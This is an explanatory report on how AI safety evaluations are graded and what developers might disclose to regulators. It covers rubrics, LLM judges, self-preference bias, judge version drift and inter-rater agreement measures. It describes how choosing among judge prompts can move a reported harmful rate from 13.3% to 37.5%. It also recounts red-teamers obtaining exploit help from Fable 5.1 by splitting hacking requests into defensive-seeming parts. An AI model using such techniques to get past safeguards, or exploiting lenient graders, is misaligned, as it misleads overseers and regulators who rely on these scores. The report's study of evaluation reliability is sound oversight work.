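# Disclosure of grading methods in AI safety evaluations submitted to regulators

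## How safety evaluations are graded and how the results reach regulators

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or will help a user do harm. Developers run most of these tests on their own models, and government institutes and outside firms run others. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks and collects its responses. A grader, which may be a biologist with a marking sheet, a few lines of code, or another language model, then scores each response. Companies report the scores in documents they publish and in others they send to authorities in the European Union and California.

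A score depends on the grader as well as the model. Two graders can give the same response different verdicts, so someone who knows only the score cannot tell how much of it is due to the model. Regulators, auditors and standards bodies therefore face the question of whether to require developers to disclose how they grade.

### From a test item to a sentence in a report

Evaluators call a single question or task a test item. Real evaluations contain questions about pathogens, but this example uses a harmless invented item: "Give a beginner complete instructions for removing limescale from a kettle." The model responds that the user should fill the kettle with water and some white vinegar, bring it to the boil, let it stand until the scale comes loose, pour the liquid away and rinse well.

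The grader scores this response against a rubric, a written set of criteria. Suppose one evaluator writes a lenient rubric that passes any response that names a suitable acid and puts the steps in a workable order. The kettle response passes. Another evaluator also requires the proportion of vinegar to water and the standing time, because they think a beginner may fail without them. The same response fails under this stricter rubric. The evaluators disagree about what "complete instructions for a beginner" means, and both views are reasonable.

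In an evaluation with 50 such items, the evaluator might decide in advance that a pass rate of 60% would indicate the capability. If the model passes 36 items (72%) under the lenient rubric, but 14 of those responses leave out a quantity or a time, it passes only 22 (44%) under the strict rubric. An evaluator using the lenient rubric would report that "the model exceeded our threshold", while one using the strict rubric would report that "the model remained below our threshold". A reader of either sentence cannot tell which rubric the evaluator used.

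The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem with a real task, also a harmless one. In *Long-Form Tasks*, written before the name change, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe asking models how to engineer a pesticide-resistant petunia. An autograder (a language model or classifier used as a grader) scored each set of instructions from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more meant "feasible". OpenAI's o1-preview performed best, with 86% of its responses marked feasible. Human experts then graded a small subset of the solutions the autograder had marked feasible, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The rubric required a response to name the specific vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, but the autograder tended to accept a generic one.

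Both graders used the same rubric, so they differed in how strictly they applied it. Pencharz and colleagues left open whether the stricter verdicts were more useful. They asked whether naming the vector affects the odds of success, and proposed dropping the criterion if the experts agreed that it does not. The subset was too small for the 70% to serve as a general error rate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, shows the last step, in which a developer turns scores into a written conclusion. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan the acquisition of a pathogen from end to end. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Alongside other tests, these scores support Anthropic's statement that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold", its label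 for the ability to help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. A slightly stricter grader could have erased the 0.01 margin on the first task. That would probably have changed nothing here, because Anthropic was already treating earlier models as having the capability and had safeguards in place. The same difference could matter much more for a developer whose model is nearing such a threshold for the first time.

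### What can act as a grader

The simplest grader is an exact match, in which software compares the response with a stored answer. This suits multiple-choice questions and short facts. A programmatic check tests whether the output works, for example whether a program passes its tests or whether the model has recovered a secret string from a computer it was supposed to break into. Automatic scoring is consistent, but it can still be wrong if the criterion is poorly chosen. Anthropic warns that the scoring in its test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening may exclude some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus.

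Free-text answers need a grader that can interpret them, such as a trained classifier, a language model or a human expert. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort text into a few fixed categories, such as "refusal" and "compliance". It is fast and cheap, and suits large volumes of responses where the distinction is simple. A general-purpose language model used as a grader, often called an LLM judge, can apply a different rubric to each question. Human experts suit tasks where telling a good answer from a plausible one takes years of training. In Anthropic's tests, specialists in biological and chemical defence rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert.

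Developers and institutes adopted LLM judges because they wanted to ask open questions, not because anyone thought the judges were better than experts. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, another account from the UK institute's years under its old name, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen preferred open questions to multiple choice because people ask chatbots open questions in real life, and because a model can find the right option in a list by ruling out the wrong ones. But the answer to an open question is typically 100 to 400 words long, and the institute asked hundreds of questions and usually collected five answers to each. With 300 questions, that makes 1,500 answers to grade for one model.

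Having experts grade every response would have been too slow and too expensive, so they graded a smaller number, and the institute calibrated an LLM judge on their grades. The judge received the question, the marking guidance and the response. It was instructed to reason step by step and then choose one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or no answer. It was also instructed not to be pedantic about exact wording. An instruction like that can make every verdict in the evaluation more or less strict, and nobody outside would know about it unless the evaluator published the prompt, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen did.

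RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best rubric-based autograder did as well as a small pilot group of non-expert human graders and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. Matching non-experts is not a demanding test for questions about virology, but the savings alone explain much of the shift to automated grading. By July 2026, the *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, described automated evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI. It also warned that evaluators who automate may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score.

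### What counts as a positive

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, while a safeguard or refusal test measures whether it will do it for someone who should not have that help. If descaling a kettle were dangerous, the kettle question could be used in either test.

A positive is a verdict of concern, as in medicine, where a positive test indicates disease. In a capability test, a response is positive if it shows the dangerous ability, so a good answer counts as a positive. In a safeguard test, a positive is a response that gives harmful help.

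Published scores do not follow this convention. For harmful requests in a single message, Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", which was 94.67% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). The grader therefore returned a positive for about 5.3% of responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which OpenAI's policies do not disallow the model's response or actions. A higher score indicates greater safety on both of these measures, but greater risk on the virology tasks.

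Strict grading also has opposite effects in the two kinds of test. It produces fewer positives in a capability test, which makes the model look less dangerous, but more positives in a safeguard test. Anthropic calls its grading of harmful requests "deliberately conservative". Many of the responses it flagged actively discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. In its new test of influence operations, partial assistance counts as harmful even if the model doesn't complete the request. If a developer says only that it "graded strictly", a regulator can't tell whether the strictness is likely to have raised or lowered the score.

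Refusals need separate handling because they are the result the developer wants in a safeguard test but can hide a model's ability in a capability test. For this reason, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen gave "no answer" its own grade, and Anthropic took several of its weapons-related scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual harmlessness safeguards. Developers also report over-refusal, the share of benign requests that the model declines. This does not count as a positive, because it is a nuisance to users and not a sign of danger.

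### How results reach the authorities

The most visible route to regulators is the model card, also called a system card, a public document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. California requires developers to publish some of this information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model, with summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any third-party evaluators.

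A Model Report is a different document from a model card. Companies that have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send it to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, before they place a model on the market. Few companies do this, since the Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Developers largely choose what goes in a model card, but the Code prescribes the contents of a Model Report, including the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The AI Office can also ask for more samples of the model's outputs, which a reader of a model card cannot do. One model can have both documents, so the regulator may have received a fuller account of grading than the model card gives. In California, large developers confidentially send the state's Office of Emergency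 Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

Outside evaluators and auditors provide another route. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but it also engaged external testers, whose findings informed its decision to launch. External testers do not necessarily use their own grading criteria. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent roughly 74 hours trying to get prohibited hacking help from Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. According to Anthropic's account of the transcripts, one consisted of finding and patching a flaw, and in the other ten the testers had split the job into defensive or educational requests. Anthropic's policy permits all of these. In four of the ten sessions, the testers did end up with a working exploit, with help from a weaker model. Whether those sessions count as failures depends on the policy, which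 Anthropic wrote. An auditor with access to confidential material can go further and issue an attestation, a public statement that it has examined details withheld from everyone else.

Finally, governments test models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models with the companies' cooperation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026 and describes it as reflecting CAISI's experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations. Even an institute that does its own grading needs to know how the developer graded before it can compare their scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they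 compare models.

### Four things a developer could disclose

The same network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published under the abbreviation AAIMES Network, recommends that evaluators state the prompt and model version of any LLM judge, the rubric given to human graders, and how extensively people audited the automated scores. It distinguishes information the public should see from information evaluators might share only with trusted bodies such as governments.

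The debate over a mandate concerns four things a developer could disclose. The first is who or what graded the responses, and under which instructions. The second is validation, which compares the grader's verdicts with human labels, or people's verdicts on the same responses. The third is the grader's error rates, meaning how often it raises a false alarm and how often it misses a response that should cause concern. The fourth is inter-rater agreement, or how far independent graders agree on the same responses.

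For the kettle test, disclosing the grader and its rubric would show whether a missing quantity meant a fail. Validation would show whether the grader applied that rule as people do, and error rates would show whether it more often wrongly passed or wrongly failed answers. Agreement among human graders bears on whether people share a standard. In Anthropic's expert tests, two chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. Each specialist rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the scores alone cannot settle whether the experts disagreed or the model performed unevenly.

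## Grader identity: what it means to say who or what graded

A grader's identity is the set of facts that determine its verdicts. A detail belongs in the description of the grader if changing only that detail, with the evaluated model's responses held constant, could change the verdicts. The name of a language model used as a grader meets this test, as do several less obvious details.

| Grader | Element | What a complete description gives |
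|---|---|---|
| Autograder | Base model and version | The exact snapshot and the dates of grading |
| Autograder | Fine-tuning | Any further training for the grading task, and whose labels it used |
| Autograder | Prompt and rubric | The full text, and what the grader sees besides the response |
| Autograder | Sampling settings | Mainly temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs |
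| Autograder | Passes and combining rule | How often it grades each response, and how several verdicts become one |
| Autograder | Unusable verdicts | What happens when it refuses or returns something unreadable |
| People | Qualifications and number | Relevant training, and how many people graded each response |
| People | Recruitment and training | Where the evaluator found them, and what practice they had with the rubric |
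| People | Affiliation | Who employs and pays them, and any part they had in designing the test |
| People | Blinding | Whether they knew which model wrote the response or what other graders decided |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, ask for much of this.

Human graders cannot be rerun, so the human half of the table is meant only to let another evaluator recruit a comparable group. This can take just a few lines. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute that tests whether chatbots admit to being AI, reports that two people labelled its users' questions. Both grew up speaking English, live in a wealthy country and have studied social data science, and one has a background in linguistics as well. It is easy to overlook whether graders were blinded. The specialists who rated Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, for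 example, had worked with the model themselves, so they knew what they were grading.

### Why a model name does not identify a grader

The clearest evidence concerns prompts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), Zhang collected six models' responses to 400 test cases from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the responses under 12 prompts that shared a single definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 13.3% under one prompt and 37.5% under another.

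Most of the variation came from surface wording. Two of the prompts had the judge check each response claim by claim in the role of an expert. The result was 13.3% when the role was "expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it was "seasoned content safety specialist".

The effect varied by model and type of request. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points. Across the six models, the rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests but by only 4.3 for chemical and biological requests. The smaller change is somewhat reassuring about the tests that matter most to regulators, but it is still large relative to that category's average rate of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which prompt was right.

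Fine-tuning can change a grader just as much. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) trained Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to grade how safely chatbots respond to vulnerable users. They compared its verdicts with reference labels that they had built from commercial models' ratings and corrected against a psychologist's. Training raised agreement on whether a user was in crisis from 0.65 to 0.82, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A report that named only the base model would describe a noticeably worse grader than the one in use.

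Sampling settings matter because a language model can return different verdicts on the same response. If an evaluator combines several passes, the combining rule matters too. Suppose a grader marks a borderline response as positive on 30% of passes, independently each time. Over three passes, a majority rule returns a positive with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. If a single positive is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and if all three passes must agree, it is 0.3³ = 0.027. The choice of rule affects only responses that the grader scores inconsistently, and there may be few of them. The grader in *REALITYTEST* was consistent over five runs on 291 of 305 responses.

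A language model used as a grader may also refuse to assess a response that contains hazardous detail, because of its own safety training. For this reason, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) did not use an LLM judge's verdicts as reference labels in *BioDisclose*, a biomedical safety benchmark. Content filters can block even harmless material. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of changes in LLM judges, reports that a filter blocked 3 of 1,498 items from a general dataset of chatbot answers.

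In a weapons test, the grader would probably refuse to grade the most explicit responses, which are also the most likely to be positive. A grader that marks 30 of 180 responses as positive and refuses to grade another 20 gives a positive rate of 16.7% if the evaluator drops the refusals, 15% if the evaluator counts them as negative, and 25% if the evaluator counts them as positive.

### Version changes

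Providers retire models, so an evaluator who keeps the same prompt and threshold may still have a different grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that used an LLM judge to select the top 30% of a pool of proposals. When Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1, 59% of the selection changed. The pipeline kept producing numbers even though the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score and so barely distinguished between them.

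*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it studied in essay scoring affected how severely the judge marked. The shifts had no consistent direction, even within one provider's models, so an evaluator cannot correct for them by assuming that newer judges are stricter. A standard measure of agreement rose between Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, then fell between 4.5 and 4.6. Both studies used graded quality scores, and yes-or-no safety verdicts may shift less.

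An outsider can see a change from version 3.1 to 3.2, but other changes don't show in the model's name. Zhu and colleagues warn that a provider may alter the snapshot, routing or filters behind a commercial model, so the description should include the dates of grading. An evaluator can also make the grading prompt stricter without disclosing it. *Who Drifted* simulates this by keeping the model and scale the same but instructing the judge to be strict and to choose the lower score when unsure between two.

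Even a fixed grader can come to agree less with human policy because the cases it grades have changed, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift." An evaluator who checked a grader on last year's models therefore can't assume that it works equally well on this year's.

### Self-preference

When a developer uses a model to grade itself or a closely related model, the grader may be too lenient, a bias researchers call self-preference. Like any lenient grading, it makes the model look more dangerous in a capability test and safer in a safeguard test.

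In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early study of self-preference, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 favoured their own summaries of news articles. Each model chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without labels showing who wrote which. If two models each prefer their own work on the same articles, at least one must be overrating it, so the result did not depend on human ratings. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better or worse, self-preference rose and fell with recognition.

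Those models are long out of date, and later researchers have found self-preference hard to measure. A judge may give high scores to answers from its own model family because they are better, or because it gives high scores to all answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how answer quality can mislead someone checking whether a judge favors its own model family. Judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers, and the paper reports each judge's average support for each family on a scale from 0 to 1. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers an average of 0.460, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501. From these scores, the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks unbiased.

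Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest. Judges from the other three families gave Qwen's answers 0.544 and Yi's 0.421, while the Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers about 0.076 more. All four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although none graded its own output. Familiarity may partly explain this, since text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and adjusting for that reduced the effect by 61%.

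General leniency makes the safety test by Keeman and Keeman harder to interpret. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote 1,000 messages in mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations, and one model from each company graded all 3,000 on a scale from 0 to 5. The Gemini judge scored Gemini's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. The GPT and Claude judges each scored their own family's messages about 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. Keeman and Keeman conclude that only Gemini showed self-preference.

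Across all the messages, however, Gemini's scores averaged about 0.7 points higher than the other two judges', so much of its premium is probably general leniency. Claude was about 0.6 points stricter than the others overall but only 0.12 points stricter on its own family's messages. It may have graded those messages more leniently, or they may have been good enough that the judges had little to disagree about.

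*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Ranking cancels out general leniency, and comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer cancels out its quality. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions (a small Qwen model) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The judges were not told which model had written each answer, and telling them reduced the effect by only 0.09 positions. Blinding an LLM judge therefore does little to reduce this bias, presumably because the judge responds to style or habits of reasoning and not to the label.

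It is less clear how far this applies to safety grading, where graders usually score responses one at a time. The judges in this experiment also gave scores, which did not follow the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower. The physicians' review was also incomplete, so the experiment compared each judge's opinions with those of other models.

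*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) comes closer to safety grading because its judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on single criteria. Software could check some of these criteria, such as whether a text contains commas. When an output failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to mark it as passing if the output was their own. In a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this error with its own code, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so it probably made few such errors with other models' code. On the instruction-following test that included the comma rule, the effect was statistically clear for only two of 12 judges. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

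Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that much of the self-preference researchers have measured in LLM judges comes from uncertainty. A model that cannot solve a problem will also struggle to judge answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer roughly at random. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, and judges often favoured the replacement nearly as much. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

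The result from Roytburg and colleagues weakens the case that models favour their own work because it is their own, but it doesn't make self-grading safe. If they are right, a model that grades itself is least reliable on the questions it gets wrong. A grader from another family also makes mistakes, but is less likely to make them on the same questions as the tested model.

The effect also varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a positive bias for GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for some weaker Claude models, and a negative bias for Llama 3 8B. An evaluator therefore can't infer a grader's bias from its maker and has to test the grader in use.

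In *REALITYTEST*, the UK institute used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade models that included several from Anthropic, the grader's own developer. One of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the highest disclosure rate of the text models, at 92%. The institute compared the grader's verdicts with human labels separately for five models. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.925 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.000 for GPT-5.1, 0.925 for a DeepSeek model, 0.900 for a Llama model and 0.725 for an audio version of GPT-4o. The institute found no systematic advantage for the Anthropic model.

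This is good evidence against a large bias, but it can't rule out a modest one, because there were only about 60 responses per model and a kappa of 0.925 means roughly three disagreements. Kappa also doesn't show which way the errors went. There was little opportunity for self-preference to affect the grades in this task, since it is usually obvious whether a chatbot has admitted to being an AI. A grader deciding whether virology advice is detailed enough has far more discretion.

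A cheaper check is to compare two autograders. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental-health chatbots, used a Gemini model to re-grade the verdicts of its GPT-4o-mini judge. The two agreed on about 60% of responses from GPT-3.5 and 62% from Gemini 2.5, and *MHSafeEval* took this as a sign that self-preference was absent. But for five of the eight chatbots, the judges agreed about as often as two coin tosses would, so comparing them can't reveal much about either judge's bias.

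### Independence

Independence concerns the grader's ties to anyone with a stake in the result. Two evaluators could grade with the same model snapshot and prompt, but only one of them might benefit from a low score. That evaluator could try several prompts and keep the one that gives the lowest score. With the prompts in Zhang's experiment, a developer could have reported either 13.3% or 37.5% for the same responses and truthfully disclosed its grader either way. A description of the final grader is therefore more informative if the developer also states how many versions it tried and how it chose between them.

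When a developer grades its own model with its own model, its staff configure the grader, and the grader may share the tested model's weaknesses. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, calls it a conflict of interest when a model, or one closely related to it, grades safety-filtered versions of that model. Switching to another company's model removes the risk of shared weaknesses, but the developer's staff still configure the grader.

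A developer that pays a contractor to grade still chooses the contractor and may set the criteria. When Trajectory Labs reported possible breaks in Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic's policy determined which of them counted. A government institute has no commercial interest in the score, but it may depend on a developer's technology, as the UK institute did when it used an Anthropic model to grade Anthropic's models. "Independent evaluation" could describe either arrangement, so a report needs to state who paid, who wrote the rubric and who made the grader.

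Keeman and Keeman disclose such ties unusually fully. They paid for all their use of the commercial models and have no relationship with the companies they criticise. They also state that their human reference was a single psychologist, who works for their lab and helped design the test. The psychologist was therefore not independent of Keeman and Keeman.

### Hard cases

If a developer reports that "an internal classifier" graded the responses, nobody outside the company can look it up or run it. A name and version number would still show whether two reports used the same classifier. To identify it properly, the developer would also have to state which model it started from, whose labels it learned from and what score counts as a positive. The source of the labels matters because a classifier can learn the errors in them. The judge that Keeman and Keeman trained learned partly from commercial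 models' ratings, which limited how well it could detect hollow empathy. A developer could also publish the classifier's grades for a fixed set of harmless responses, so that outsiders could detect later changes without seeing how it works.

When a panel of judges does the grading, the grader is the whole panel plus its rule for combining verdicts. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families. A mixed panel can reduce self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' study, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Averaging works less well when one member misses most of the failures. In Keeman and Keeman's test, Gemini marked 9.7% of the messages in crisis situations as failures and Claude marked 30.8%, so an equal-weight average carried Gemini's leniency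 into the final score. A rule that sends a message to a human whenever any judge flags it would have used the same three models very differently.

A person who sees the autograder's verdict before giving their own is also hard to classify. They may defer to it, especially on borderline responses, so their label is partly the autograder's and an evaluator shouldn't use it as an independent check. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the automated label from their annotators.

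A similar problem arises when people review only the responses that an autograder has flagged. In the UK institute's petunia test, the experts could downgrade solutions that the autograder had accepted, but they could not restore a good one that it had rejected. The autograder was the only grader for every response the experts did not see, yet a report could truthfully state that human experts had reviewed the results.

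## Inter-rater agreement: how far human graders agree with each other

Inter-rater agreement measures how consistently human graders give the same response the same verdict. This matters because evaluators usually check an autograder against human verdicts, and in some tests people do all the grading. If two qualified people would often grade the same response differently, the result depends partly on who graded it.

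### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of responses on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be misleading, because two graders who mark nearly everything safe will agree most of the time even if they never read the responses.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept their own overall rate of "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts but assigned them independently. *Beyond kappa* calculates Pₑ by multiplying the two graders' rates for each verdict and adding the products. A negative kappa means the graders agreed less often than chance would predict.

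Kappa suits two graders who choose between unordered categories, such as safe and unsafe. Fleiss' kappa is a version for larger groups. It requires the same number of graders for every response and ignores any order in the categories (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).

Krippendorff's alpha avoids both restrictions. It is calculated as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, show how to compute it for any number of graders, with missing verdicts, and on ordered scales, where scores of 1 and 4 count as a larger disagreement than scores of 3 and 4. It therefore suits a pool of graders who each mark part of the data. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers scored reports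 about AI models, and the pairs who double-checked each other changed from item to item. Alpha was 0.75 for reports issued at a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. The paper also reports percentages, which are easier to picture than an alpha. The pairs gave identical scores 85.4% of the time and came within one point 96.2% of the time.

### The same graders, 95% or 0.26

Suppose two people grade 1,000 responses in a safeguard test:

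| | Second grader: unsafe | Second grader: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: unsafe | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| First grader: safe | 25 | 940 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

Two graders agree on 950 of 1,000 responses, so raw agreement is 95%. Each marks 3.5% of responses unsafe, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.035² + 0.965² = 0.9325. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9325) / (1 − 0.9325), or about 0.26. Alpha is also about 0.26.

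Both figures are correct. The 95% agreement comes almost entirely from plainly safe responses. Agreement is much lower on the unsafe responses that a safety evaluation is meant to find. When one grader marks a response unsafe, the other agrees in only 10 of 35 cases (29%).

Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on prevalence. If two graders each catch 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, making their mistakes independently, their agreement depends on how many responses are unsafe. When half are unsafe, their raw agreement is 89% and their kappa is 0.78. When 2% are unsafe, raw agreement rises to 96% and kappa falls to 0.42, even though the graders' error rates have not changed. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots the same effect at the other extreme, where most cases are positive. Geijer and colleagues conclude that kappas from different studies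 are reliably comparable only in broad terms.

When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can become useless. If the two graders in the table had agreed that 950 responses were safe and never agreed that one was unsafe, kappa would have been slightly below zero, with raw agreement still at 95%. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes cases of this kind. When eight people tested a hospital checklist in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, one item had 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027. On five other items, everyone gave the same answer throughout, so kappa could not be calculated. The same would happen if a model refused every harmful request and the graders marked every response safe.

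Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays close to raw agreement when one verdict dominates. For the table above it is 0.95. AC2 is a related measure for ordered scales. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where people rated how harmful models' outputs were, AC2 was high although alpha was low and exact agreement only moderate. Most disagreements were by a single step on the scale, which AC2 penalizes only lightly.

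A rule that required only "an agreement figure" would let a developer report either 0.95 or 0.26 for the same verdicts. Adding a word like "moderate" would not help, because verbal scales differ. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* applies two common scales, on which a kappa of 0.7 is either "substantial" or "moderate", and 0.26 is either "fair" or "minimal". Landis and Koch, who devised the more generous scale, called its cut-offs arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*.

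Requiring both raw agreement and kappa would be better, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both for this reason. Even with both figures, a reader needs the full table to tell whether the graders made scattered errors or applied different standards. Suppose the first grader had marked all 50 disputed responses unsafe and the second had marked them all safe. Raw agreement would still be 95% and kappa would be 0.27, but the first grader would put the unsafe rate at 6% and the second at 1%, where before they had both put it at 3.5%.

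A regulator can calculate every measure above from the table, which contains only four numbers and reveals nothing hazardous. For more than two graders or categories, the equivalent is a table for each pair of graders or an anonymised list of verdicts. *Measuring agreement among several raters* also advises checking each category's contribution to kappa, because the total can hide a low value in one category.

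A breakdown of agreement by tested model is also useful. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), alpha for harm ratings was 0.799 overall, but 0.818 for GPT-4o's outputs and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Claude's outputs may have been harder to judge, or more of them may have fallen into one category, which alone would have lowered alpha.

Small samples make estimates of agreement less certain. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, two experts graded 158 representative outputs and 40 borderline ones. The 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.69 to 0.87 on the representative outputs and from 0.57 to 0.91 on the borderline ones. The second interval is too wide to show whether the experts agreed less on the borderline outputs.

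### Why graders disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness, such as when a tired grader skips a paragraph or clicks the wrong box. Evaluators can estimate how often this happens by giving graders some responses twice, and can check whether one grader's scores differ from everyone else's. In the hospital checklist, the few items with lower agreement were largely due to a single rater.

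A vague rubric can make even careful graders disagree. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which trains a model to detect unsafe reasoning, has a middle category for responses that show an intent to help with harm but lack concrete steps, and also for "benign advice that could be misused". Almost any chemistry lesson could be misused, so graders have to decide which benign advice belongs in the category. By contrast, the two people who checked the biomedical grading for Zhu and colleagues had four defined levels of disclosure and a list of critical details for each scenario. They reached a kappa of 0.932 on 250 responses. Without a comparison group, it's unclear how much of this agreement was due to the rubric, but the result shows that people can agree closely about hazardous biology.

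Missing expertise is harder to detect because it doesn't necessarily lower agreement. Two graders with no laboratory training may both accept a protocol that a virologist would immediately recognize as unworkable, and their kappa would still be high. Agreement shows that graders apply a similar standard, not that the standard is right, so a report also has to state the graders' qualifications.

Finally, competent people may hold different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages without knowing which model had written each one. They practised together for 90 minutes first and used a detailed rubric with eight 5-point scales. Reliability was poor on every scale. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the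 ratings that reflects differences between the responses rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below a common minimum of 0.40.

Agreement was lowest on whether a response was clear about the limits of an AI, with an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a response deserved a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

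Neither of them was being careless. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but the rubric was partly to blame too.

The rubric did not specify whether an explicit reminder was necessary, and adding a sentence on this would probably have removed most of the disagreement. But someone would still have had to decide which psychiatrist's standard to include. A precise rubric can make graders agree, but their agreement doesn't show that the rubric's standard is right.

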